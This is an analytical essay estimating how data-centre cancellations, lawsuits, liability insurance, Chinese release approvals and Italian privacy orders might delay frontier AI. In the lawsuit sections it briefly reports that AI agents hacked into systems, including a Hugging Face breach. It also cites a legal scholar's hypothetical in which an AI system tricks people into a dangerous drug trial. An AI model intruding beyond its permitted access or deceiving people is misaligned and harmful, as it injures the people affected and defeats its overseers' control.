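Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for chips and other computing hardware. Cooling and other equipment raise a site's total power use by 20% to 50%. On these figures, the $260 billion of projects cancelled in 2026 would have had a total power capacity of roughly eight gigawatts if their budgets included the computing hardware, or about 25 gigawatts if they covered only land, buildings and equipment such as cooling. Announcements often don't make clear whether the budget includes computing hardware.

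Developers started building far more than eight gigawatts in the same period. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) uses satellite images to determine when construction began at more than a thousand American data centres. Developers began building 38 gigawatts in the 12 months before the November report, twice as much as in the previous 12. At that date, 58 gigawatts were under construction and 65 were operating.

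Construction starts fell in the third quarter, from a record 11.7 gigawatts to 8.4. That was still 55% more than a year earlier, and October was the second-biggest month on record. October's largest new buildings included a 720-megawatt data centre for Anthropic in West Virginia and a 461-megawatt one for Oracle and OpenAI in Michigan. Local opposition may have contributed to the third-quarter fall, as may shortages of power and equipment, but a single quarter is too short to tell.

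Those shortages also limit how much delay local opposition can add, since many sites would open late anyway. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports a forecast that 30% to 50% of the large data centres due in 2026 would be late because of a combination of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition.

### From lost capacity to lost time

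A simple formula turns lost capacity into a delay:

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ ln(g)

Here *f* is the share of planned capacity that developers lose, *g* is the number by which capacity multiplies each year, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss leaves developers with 1 − *f* of the capacity they planned. The formula gives the time it takes for growth to multiply what remains by 1 ÷ (1 − *f*), which is when they catch up with the original plan.

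Suppose Texas, which has a quarter of the coming capacity, permanently blocked every new data centre and nobody built replacements elsewhere. Then *f* is 0.25. Ostrovsky reports that the power needs of frontier training and of data centres have roughly doubled each year, so *g* is 2. The delay is 0.288 ÷ 0.693 = 0.415 years, or about five months.

Faster growth shortens the delay. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which makes *g* about 2.3 and cuts the delay to just over four months. If growth slowed to 50% a year, the same loss would cause a delay of eight and a half months.

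The formula also treats existing data centres as negligible. This is reasonable after several years of doubling, but not at first. If capacity would have doubled in a year and a quarter of the planned addition is never built, developers end the year with 1.75 times their original capacity instead of twice as much, which puts them only 2.3 months behind. The delay approaches five months if they lose a quarter of their planned additions every year.

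The next table applies both versions to the 2026 figures. It compares the cancelled capacity with about 28 gigawatts of construction starts, which is nine months' worth at Cleanview's annual rate. Many cancelled projects would have failed anyway, so two rows count only 40% of the loss. 40% is the share of announced American capacity under active development, according to the American Public Power Association (2026), which cites the research firm Wood Mackenzie.

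| What developers lose | *f* | Delay after one year of losses | Delay if the losses continue for years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 GW cancelled, 40% of it realistic | 10% | 0.9 months | 1.8 months |
| 8 GW cancelled, all of it realistic | 22% | 2.0 months | 4.3 months |
| 25 GW cancelled, 40% of it realistic | 26% | 2.4 months | 5.2 months |
| 25 GW cancelled, all of it realistic | 47% | 4.6 months | 11 months |
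| Everything planned in the nine states with a pause or a promised one | 41% | 4.0 months | 9.1 months |

The last row uses Cleanview's finding that nine states, which together have 41% of planned capacity, have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause. This row is an extreme case because most of these pauses would be temporary and some would have exceptions. Ohio's governor-elect, Amy Acton, wants only a conditional pause.

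These estimates probably exaggerate the effect on frontier AI. The cancelled projects include data centres for ordinary cloud services, and a well-funded laboratory can outbid other customers for the remaining capacity, so a shortage would mainly affect smaller companies. The formula also measures the delay in computing power, not in the ability of models, which improves for other reasons as well. *Sanders's Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that even a full year without construction might delay frontier models by only a few months, because companies would spend more on research into using their existing data centres better.

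The current total excludes projects with undisclosed budgets, and it could still grow. About $1 trillion of planned investment faces meaningful local opposition, according to Heatmap, and about half of the projects that met opposition in 2026 were cancelled. If that rate holds, the eventual loss could be close to double the current total.

### Building somewhere else

The table also assumes that a cancelled data centre never reappears, but developers have several ways round a local ban.

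Developers' easiest response to local opposition is to move to a friendlier county or state. Network World's *North American data center vacancy holds at just 1%* (2026) reports that 77% of the capacity under construction in North America in mid-2026 was in new markets such as West Texas rather than established ones such as Northern Virginia. Developers moved mainly for electricity and land, not to escape opposition, but the figure shows that the industry can build in places with almost no history of data centres. Ostrovsky notes that laboratories could also split a training run across several sites linked by fibre-optic cable.

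As restrictions spread, it gets harder for a developer driven out of one town to move to the next, which may already be closed to data centres. Councils in Wisconsin and Alabama acted because neighbouring towns had attracted developers, and in California's San Gabriel Valley at least three cities have passed moratoriums, according to Governing (2026).

Companies can also build abroad, though few seem to be leaving so far. North America accounted for 13.5 of the roughly 18 gigawatts of data-centre capacity that customers leased worldwide in the third quarter, a record for the region. Asia-Pacific took 3.4 gigawatts and Europe 1.1, according to InfoCom's *Ξεπέρασε το σύνολο του 2025 η ισχύς των data centers* (2026). Other regions are growing faster from a smaller base. Days after the midterms, Trump threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres overseas, which makes building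 abroad riskier.

Developers can bypass the utility by generating power on site. By mid-2026 they had plans for 189 gigawatts of gas generation at American data centres, about twice as much as six months earlier, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026). Many of these plants will never be built, but the approach works. xAI used gas turbines to bring a 140-megawatt data centre into operation in 122 days. A developer with its own turbines can avoid a pause on grid connections like the one in Texas, but it still needs land and usually an air permit. On-site generation may also anger neighbours more. Ostrovsky cites a study that found a spike in nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, near xAI's turbines in Memphis.

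Local opposition has probably not delayed any frontier model yet, because the data centres that opened in 2026 mostly date from decisions made around two years earlier, before the wave of bans. The cancellations of 2026 could delay developers' growth in computing power by up to two or three months from about 2028, though moving projects elsewhere should reduce that, perhaps to a few weeks. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* also predicts that local pauses will not slow the national build-out. That prediction seems more likely to hold for scattered local bans than for a long moratorium in Texas, which has absorbed much of the industry's growth.

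### The precedent of nuclear power

American utilities had almost stopped ordering nuclear reactors before the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. They ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973. American nuclear power is nevertheless the usual example of an industry that public fear stopped, and in the popular account the accident turned the country against reactors and led utilities to give up building them.

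J. Samuel Walker, for many years the official historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, attributes the slump largely to economics. Demand for electricity grew by about 7% a year before the 1973 oil crisis and less than half as fast afterwards, so utilities no longer needed all the plants they had planned. Inflation and high interest rates also made reactors much more expensive, because utilities had to borrow for years before a reactor produced any power to sell.

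Other scholars give politics a larger part. In *Collapse of an Industry* (1988), the sociologist John L. Campbell stresses that American institutions gave opponents many chances to intervene, through licensing hearings, courts and state governments. Their challenges delayed nuclear plants, and at the interest rates of the time each extra year was very expensive. Some of the cost came from the opposition, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

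In a few cases local refusal was decisive by itself. The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never operated commercially, because Suffolk County decided in 1983 that nobody could evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in emergency planning. A moratorium can also last for decades if it depends on a condition that nobody meets. California passed a law in 1976 that bars new reactors until the federal government has an approved way to dispose of their waste, and it is still in force.

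As with the telecoms collapse, the main difference from AI is demand. A utility that abandoned a reactor in 1978 was often relieved, because it had too few customers for the power. In 2026 only about 1% of North American data-centre space was vacant, and some customers were signing contracts for space that would not be ready until 2028, so a company that lost a site had a strong reason to look for another. Data centres also take a couple of years to build, compared with a decade or more for many reactors, which gives opponents less time to intervene once construction starts.

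If demand for AI weakened, local opposition could do much more damage, because developers would have less reason to pay for a long fight or a second site. People could then credit bans with ending projects that developers already wanted to drop.

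## Lawsuits and liability

Anyone harmed by an AI system can sue its developer. A lawsuit requires neither a new law, which a legislature needs to restrict training, nor control over land, which a council needs to stop a data centre. A court can make the developer pay *damages*, meaning compensation, and can also issue an *injunction*, an order to do something or stop doing it. The prospect of damages may persuade a developer to delay a release, while an injunction against the release would force it to.

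### How the threat of damages can delay a release

Suppose a developer can release a model now or spend another month on safeguards. If it cares only about money, it will wait when

(*p* − *q*) × *D* > *L*

Here *p* is the chance that the model causes serious harm if it is released now, *q* is the chance if it is released a month later, *D* is what the developer would have to pay for that harm, and *L* is the profit it loses by waiting. Suppose *D* is $20 billion and the extra month cuts the chance of harm from 3% to 1%. Waiting then saves the developer 2% of $20 billion, or $400 million, on average. If *L* is $300 million, the developer should wait.

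Small changes to the example reverse the decision.

| Situation | Expected damages avoided | Profit lost | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developer would pay for all the harm | $400 million | $300 million | Wait |
| Victims can prove only half the harm | $200 million | $300 million | Release now |
| Developer has only $8 billion to pay with | $160 million | $300 million | Release now |
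| A rival is about to launch | $400 million | $600 million | Release now |

Harm from AI can be hard to prove because a victim of fraud, for example, may never learn which model the fraudster used. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), which is about AI legal advice, adds that individual cases often cost too much to bring and that providers limit their liability by contract. It also cites the legal scholar Steven Shavell's point that a company will disregard any damages beyond what it can pay. The biggest frontier developers are now worth around a trillion dollars or more, so only a catastrophe would make them "judgment-proof", the legal term for being unable to pay the damages owed.

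Competition from a rival, as in the last row, is probably the most common reason to release early. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists a race for market share among the pressures that distort frontier developers' decisions. Even then, waiting might be better for society, because customers who switch to the rival still get a model.

Damages can affect a model's release date only if delaying the release would avoid them. A company that owes $1 billion for something it did last year will owe the same amount whether it releases its next model in June or July.

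### Suits over harm to users

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months. Their complaint alleged that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety testing for its model GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google. Liability is supposed to prevent decisions like this, but the model had been public for 15 months when the Raines sued. There were no reports of a verdict or settlement by early December 2026.

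Other families had already sued Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters and celebrities. Duffy (2026) reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the company, its founders and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle five cases on undisclosed terms. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, filed the first. Google, also a defendant, now employs both founders.

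In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI denied responsibility, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts accept this argument, developers will have less reason to delay a model because of what its users might do.

The suits did change products. Character.AI limited users under 18 to two hours of chat a day and then, in November 2025, ended open-ended chats for them. Fortune (2025) reports that the company cited questions from regulators as at least part of the reason, so the suits were not the only cause. OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, saying that few people still used it.

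As far as outsiders can tell, none of these changes required a new training run or delayed a frontier model. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 within four months of the Raines' complaint. The best estimate of the delay is zero, although OpenAI may have spent a few extra days testing how new models respond to teenagers in distress.

Lawsuits can be much more serious for a weaker company. Character.AI, valued at $1 billion in 2023, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It blamed legal expenses and the cost of computing power and staff, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's technology and some other intellectual property. If nobody buys the chatbot business, the company will close it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes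 $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Character.AI was not a frontier developer, and its closure would remove an app rather than delay a leading model.

Meta's experience with social media suggests how a richer company would cope with lawsuits. In 2026 a New Mexico jury awarded $375 million over harm to children. A judge then added more than $500 million and ordered Meta to overhaul its products for young users, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge nixes Meta's attempts to quash star witness, key evidence* (2026). Meta also agreed to a wider settlement of $18 billion, which Florida and New Mexico rejected, according to the Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*. The $18 billion is about an eighth of the maximum Meta planned to spend on data centres and other long-lived assets in 2026. Meta agreed to the settlement in August and raised the lower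 end of its spending plan in October.

### Copyright

Authors and publishers have sued most frontier developers for training models on their work without permission. The developers' main defence is *fair use*, an American rule that allows some copying without a licence, especially when the result serves a new purpose and does not replace the original.

Two judges in California ruled in June 2025 on whether training AI models on copyrighted books is fair use. William Alsup held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered too little evidence that its models hurt their book sales, but he warned that copying books for training would often be illegal.

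Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book for roughly 480,000 books. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, so a jury could have awarded anything from $360 million to $72 billion. An award near the maximum could have bankrupted the company and set it back by years. Anthropic had just raised $13 billion when it announced the settlement in September 2025, and the payment came to about a ninth of that. It released Claude Sonnet 4.5 the same month. The settlement required Anthropic to destroy the pirated files but let it keep its models.

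Copyright has come closest to stopping an AI company in the case of ROSS Intelligence, a small firm that used case summaries from Westlaw, a legal database, to train a rival search tool. Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, sued in May 2020, and ROSS closed in early 2021 because it could not afford the lawsuit. More than five years later, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that ROSS's copying was not fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court distinguished the tool from generative AI, which leaves open whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

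An injunction could constrain a frontier developer more than an award of damages would. The New York Times, one of the publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft, has asked for the destruction of models that contain its work. A court can order the destruction of infringing copies, but judges have not settled whether a model counts as a copy. Since a 2006 Supreme Court decision, plaintiffs who want a permanent injunction have also had to show that money would not be an adequate remedy and that the order would not harm the public. Many publishers have sold licences to AI companies, which makes it hard to argue that money is inadequate.

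Even a successful injunction might come too late to matter. According to Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026), the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November 2026, nearly three years after the newspaper sued. Most of the models in the original complaint are obsolete. But a ruling that training itself is illegal would also apply to new models, so developers would have to buy licences or train again on other data, which could take months.

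A single ruling is also unlikely to bind every developer. A group of writers including the journalist John Carreyrou sued Anthropic, Google, xAI and three other companies together, but a judge told them to bring separate cases, according to Law360's *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*. Separate cases cost the writers more and may end differently.

Copyright lawsuits have not visibly delayed frontier AI so far. Public alarm about the speed of AI plays little part in them, since most of the plaintiffs want control over their work or payment for it.

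### Asking a court to stop development

The best-known legal claims over the 2026 hacking by AI agents come from states and campaign groups rather than the companies whose systems the agents entered. On 14 October eight states sued OpenAI, mainly for making false promises of safety. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the complaints cite the company's own admissions about the Hugging Face breach, and that Iowa added a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents. The states want financial penalties and an order barring OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models follow human values.

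Florida had gone further two weeks earlier. It had sued OpenAI in June over harm to users, and on 28 September it asked the judge for a temporary injunction against developing any new model without independent safeguards and approval. WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* reports that Florida argues it needs to show only that it is likely to win, not that the harm would be irreparable. An order would be a binding constraint on training, but perhaps only inside Florida. Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI* points out that the law behind the request makes injunctions "effective throughout the state", which would do little to constrain a company that trains its models elsewhere.

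The motion was still pending in mid-November. It did not cause OpenAI's September pause in training, which the company had announced three days earlier.

Four campaign groups sought the broadest order when they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on 12 November. They asked for an immediate ban on developing or deploying anything more capable than each company's best current model. One of the groups, the Alliance for Secure AI, is led by Brendan Steinhauser, the strategist who commented on the Texas election. The ban would apply to all five companies at the same time, so none could use the pause to overtake the others. It could delay the field until it ended or developers elsewhere caught up.

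The groups rely on a California law against unfair business practices. According to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's policies on safe AI and computer security. It helps that several of the companies have their headquarters in or near San Francisco. But private plaintiffs can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. An organisation can sometimes meet that test by counting the staff time it spent fighting the practice, but the companies will certainly dispute this.

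The companies can also point out that California's legislature chose, in SB 53, to regulate frontier AI through disclosure rather than a ban. A judge may be reluctant to freeze an industry that the legislature decided to allow. If a judge did order a freeze, the companies would appeal within hours, and a higher court could suspend the order during the appeal. A long freeze from this suit therefore seems unlikely.

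The most dangerous claim against a frontier developer to reach a jury so far was Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI. He accused the company of abandoning its non-profit mission, and sought more than $100 billion for its charitable arm and the removal of Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. In May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). A win for Musk could have disrupted OpenAI badly, but the suit was about who controlled the company and its money, not the speed of AI.

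Public alarm is much easier to trace in the suits against development. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Florida's motion quotes Jacob Coxon's resignation post, published three weeks before the filing. If a court grants any of the orders sought in these suits, alarm will have helped produce a binding constraint on training without a new law.

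### Can liability prevent a catastrophe?

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that tort law, which lets people sue for harm, should be the main restraint on frontier AI. He argues that developers impose risks on everyone else, and that making them pay for the harm gives them a reason to reduce it. A regulator would have to write detailed rules for a technology it understands less well than the laboratories do. Under liability, the laboratories choose the safeguards themselves and pay for the harm if they choose badly.

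Weil prefers *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for harm even if it was careful. Under *negligence*, the usual rule, a company that follows accepted practice is generally safe from suits, so it gains little by inventing better safeguards. Strict liability gives it a reason to invent them, which is important because nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliable.

Liability works poorly for a disaster so large that the developer could not pay for it, or that left no working court to sue in. Weil proposes charging developers for near misses. In his example, an AI system tricks 100 people into a dangerous drug trial, harming each by $100,000. The jury also decides that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost is $2 billion, so each victim would receive $20 million on top of the $100,000.

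The extra payment, 200 times the actual harm here, is *punitive damages*, meaning money beyond compensation. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten times or more would be constitutional. Weil acknowledges that courts dislike high multiples and usually require malice or recklessness. A jury would also have to put a number on a disaster that never happened. But Weil points out that a regulator has to make a similar estimate with less information, before anything has gone wrong.

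Weil also concedes that the scheme fails if near misses are rare. The 2026 Hugging Face breach helps his case because it looks like the kind of warning he had in mind. On his reasoning, a court should hold OpenAI liable for what its agents might have done as well as what they did.

van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave liability a smaller role, as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. Ketan Ramakrishnan has since taken a harsher view, and in an extract published by The ALI Adviser calls tort liability inadequate and in some respects "actively perverse". Ramakrishnan stresses that society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks of their models, and wants government bodies or neutral experts to investigate and reduce those risks before any harm occurs.

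The recent suits show how liability could discourage that discovery. The eight states used OpenAI's own account of the Hugging Face breach against it, and Florida quoted warnings from the company's chief scientist and a board member. A cautious lawyer might now advise a laboratory to investigate less and write less down.

Liability seems to work best on harms that are frequent, provable and small enough to pay for, like those to young chatbot users. The ordinary rules are too weak for a catastrophe, and Weil's remedy would require changing the law before one happens.

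### Insurance and its limits

Compulsory insurance would make developers face the cost of a disaster in advance. Under Weil's version, developers would need more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that could neither buy the cover nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy the model, so an insurer's refusal would delay a release much as a regulator's would.

Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI and so has an interest in the idea, wants an insurance requirement limited to catastrophic risks. It would encourage the few big developers to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, and prevent a company from insuring itself through a subsidiary. Each developer would then have a reason to check the others' safety. Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless governments require it.

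Ordinary insurers have been moving away from AI risk. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use the exclusions. Since January 2026 insurers have also had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general business cover. These exclusions mostly affect companies that use AI, so they may slow adoption more than training. But *Acting with AI* (2026) notes that some insurers already sell policies specifically for AI.

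The largest risks may be uninsurable at any price. According to the campaign groups' complaint, Anthropic warned in a November filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If so, requiring full cover would amount to banning the most capable models. A lower requirement would let developers release them but leave the worst losses uninsured.

### Bills to widen or narrow liability

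Since January 2026, California has barred developers from defending themselves by saying that an AI system acted autonomously, which would otherwise be an obvious defense in cases about agents. Victims still have to prove that the system caused the harm and that the developer is legally responsible. Florida's attorney general wants criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes.

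Two Senate bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue over AI systems under federal product liability law, as they might sue over a faulty car. The RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from many suits over mistakes that doctors, lawyers and other professionals make with AI, if the developers publish enough about how their models work. Neither has become law. Any bill that hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse, and its supporters would have to introduce it again.

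## Permission to release in China and Europe

A regulator whose approval a developer needs can block a model's release, whereas lawsuits usually come after the model is public. China has required such approval since August 2023. The European Union does not, but its regulators can restrict a service once it is available, and companies sometimes hold products back from Europe because they are unsure how those regulators will react.

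### How a Chinese chatbot gets approval

China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to anyone who offers AI-generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers must file a service with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, if it could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which in practice includes nearly every public chatbot. A company that only develops a model, or uses one internally, does not have to file, according to Mondaq's *企业AI备案了吗*, a guide for businesses.

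On paper, filing looks like simple registration. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, drew on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024 and described something much closer to a licence:

1. The company registers its algorithm, which is mostly a formality.
2. It submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, its rules for annotating training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
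3. It gives the provincial internet regulator test accounts, so that officials or their contractors can try the model before the public does.
4. If the officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and tries again. Nobody formally fails, but a company can stay in this loop for a long time.
5. Once the CAC is satisfied, the service joins a published list.

The lawyers disagreed about who really decides. Some said provincial offices run the tests themselves, and others said these offices only forward the documents to the central CAC. Both may be true in different provinces.

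The tests mainly cover content. Tech Jack Solutions, a consultancy that sells help with filings, says a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of 1,000 test questions, and at least 96% of 4,000 hand-checked items of training data must pass. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the 2024 safety requirements listed more than 30 risks. Some, such as copyright infringement and leaks of personal data, are familiar elsewhere, while others concern answers about China's political system and history.

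Approval is weak evidence that a model is safe. In 2026 Chinese police inspected AI services that had completed filing and found problems with training data at more than 60% of the companies. ITHome's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) quotes the police ministry's advice that filing is an entry procedure, not proof of safety.

An app that just calls a model already on the list needs only a lighter registration with the local regulator. Foreign companies mostly use this route, as Mercedes-Benz did when it built its Chinese voice assistant on a ByteDance model. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *外资企业大模型落地中国* (2026), a law firm's guide, describes it as impractical for an overseas model to serve the Chinese public directly. But OpenAI and Anthropic also refuse to offer their models in China, so the filing system is not the only reason ChatGPT and Claude are unavailable there.

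### Ernie Bot's wait

Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, on 16 March 2023 and opened it to the general public on 31 August. For the 168 days in between, only business customers and invited users could try it.

The rules probably did not cause all of that delay, because new chatbots often start with a limited test. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to a waiting list on 21 March 2023 and removed the list 50 days later. If Baidu would have needed the same 50 days anyway, the wait for permission added 118 days, or just under four months. That estimate depends on one comparison with a company in another country, so it could easily be off by a month or two in either direction.

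For most of those months, Baidu was waiting for the rules to take effect. The CAC published a strict draft in April and a milder final version in July. Baidu opened Ernie Bot 16 days after the final version took effect.

Several rivals, including Zhipu and Baichuan, opened their chatbots to the public on the same day, so Baidu lost little ground in China. Baidu also kept developing the underlying model, releasing a new version in June, while the public was still waiting for the chatbot, and another in October.

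### How fast approvals are now

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has approved services much faster since then. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives the total at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the total at the end of 2025. The latest figure is in the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

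| Date | Services approved so far | Average per month in the preceding period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2024 | 302 | 20 (during 2024) |
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 37 |
| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 30 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 63 |

Another 955 apps had completed the lighter registration by the end of October. These totals don't measure how long each service waits, and the CAC does not publish a list of services still trying to get through. Some of the recent growth may reflect stricter enforcement. A campaign that began in April 2026 made unfiled services a priority, and its first phase dealt with over 14,000 AI products that broke various rules.

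*The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026) reports that Beijing, where many of the leading developers are based, cut the average wait from four months to two by giving companies individual guidance. The officials who announced this had an obvious interest in reporting a short wait. According to Tech Jack Solutions, consultation before formal submission takes another one to three months, so a newcomer might need three to five months in all.

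It is harder to tell whether approvals delay China's best models. UDN's *AI突圍！北京大模型雙星 全球暴紅* (2026) reports that Zhipu upgrades its leading model, GLM, about every two months. Zhipu could keep that pace even if every version waited two months for approval, because an equal delay to each version wouldn't change the time between releases.

The CAC's notice is more useful. It lists 133 new services in September and October 2026 but only one change to an existing filing, which suggests most upgrades do not go through the whole process again. According to Bit Wise, officials stay in contact with providers after launch, so an upgrade may still need informal approval. The best estimate is that the process delays a company's first chatbot by a few months and later versions by perhaps days or weeks, and does not delay training. A good test of this estimate for later versions would compare the day a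 developer publishes a model for download with the day its Chinese app starts using it.

Apple waited much longer. It launched Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features, in the US in October 2024, and completed its Chinese filing on 8 July 2026, more than 20 months later, according to UDN's *陸版蘋果AI上線 快了*. Apple then announced that a test version with some of the features would come out in November. Apple spent part of the wait looking for a local partner, since the Chinese version runs on models from Alibaba and Baidu. But Alibaba was reportedly building the main system by February 2025, 17 months before the filing was completed, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Finally Cleared to Launch in China* (2026). Apple's phone shipments in China still grew by 24% in the year to the second quarter of 2026.

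### China's proposed export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban the export of six and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026).

For the most capable models, a licence would be necessary if any one of three conditions applied. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains them:

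- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train the model. No Chinese model had reached this by 20 October. The largest had used about a fifth as many, partly because China is short of computing power.
- The model has at least two trillion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. Four Chinese models did, including Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.
- The model ranks in the global top ten on some measure, such as performance, usage or safety. The draft does not say whose ranking counts.

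The second condition catches models that the first one misses. Many Chinese developers save computing power with a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of itself for each token. A common estimate of training compute is six times the parameters in use times the number of training tokens. Take an imaginary model with 2.4 trillion parameters that uses 95 billion at a time and trains on 40 trillion tokens:

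6 × 95 billion × 40 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵

That is less than a quarter of the first threshold, though the model is well above the second.

The controls would depend heavily on how a company supplies its model. ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the commerce ministry's explanation, which the table summarises.

| How foreigners get a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
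| --- | --- |
| Through an API, app, website or online software | No control |
| As a small version that runs on their own device | No control |
| From weights or papers that are already public | No control |
| From newly published open weights | Automatic licence |
| From the Chinese company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| By installing it on other servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

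Most foreign users would notice little. The heaviest burden would fall on companies that want to install a Chinese model on a foreign customer's machines.

These were still proposals in late November, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). But one part took effect immediately, requiring companies to register exports of the listed technologies in advance. Registration has caused little delay so far, since DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered and released their models within a week, according to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*.

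The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) argues that the controls are likely to hamper development, because Chinese laboratories are training ever larger models. Alibaba plans some with five to ten trillion parameters. The controls could hamper development if exporters lose enough foreign income, but the draft doesn't restrict training or cover the usual ways of selling access. For now it may even speed up releases, because the controls don't apply to models that are already public, so developers have a reason to publish large ones before the final version takes effect.

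The commerce ministry said it wanted to stop criminals and hostile groups from using AI to attack sensitive systems. ChinaTalk also attributes the controls to a wish to protect Chinese intellectual property. Both are official concerns, and there is no sign that the Chinese public asked for the controls.

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy was the first Western country to make a leading chatbot, ChatGPT, unavailable. On 31 March 2023 its data-protection authority, the Garante, announced an order under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) that temporarily stopped OpenAI from processing Italian users' personal data. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting huge amounts of personal data to train its models, told people too little about it, produced false statements about them and did not check users' ages. A ChatGPT data leak eleven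 days earlier had drawn attention to the service.

OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. In April the Garante listed what the company had to change, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after 28 days. It had added clearer privacy notices, a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training, and an age check that relied mostly on users' own statements. The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company said it would appeal.

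The block cut off ChatGPT, but Italians could still use GPT-4 through Microsoft's Bing. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian GitHub users fell by about half in the first two working days, then recovered. They also found that the use of VPNs and other tools for getting round blocks increased.

The Garante's action against DeepSeek was faster and has had a more lasting effect. On 28 January 2025 it asked the Chinese company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores the next day. The company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante called this answer completely insufficient, ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data and opened an investigation.

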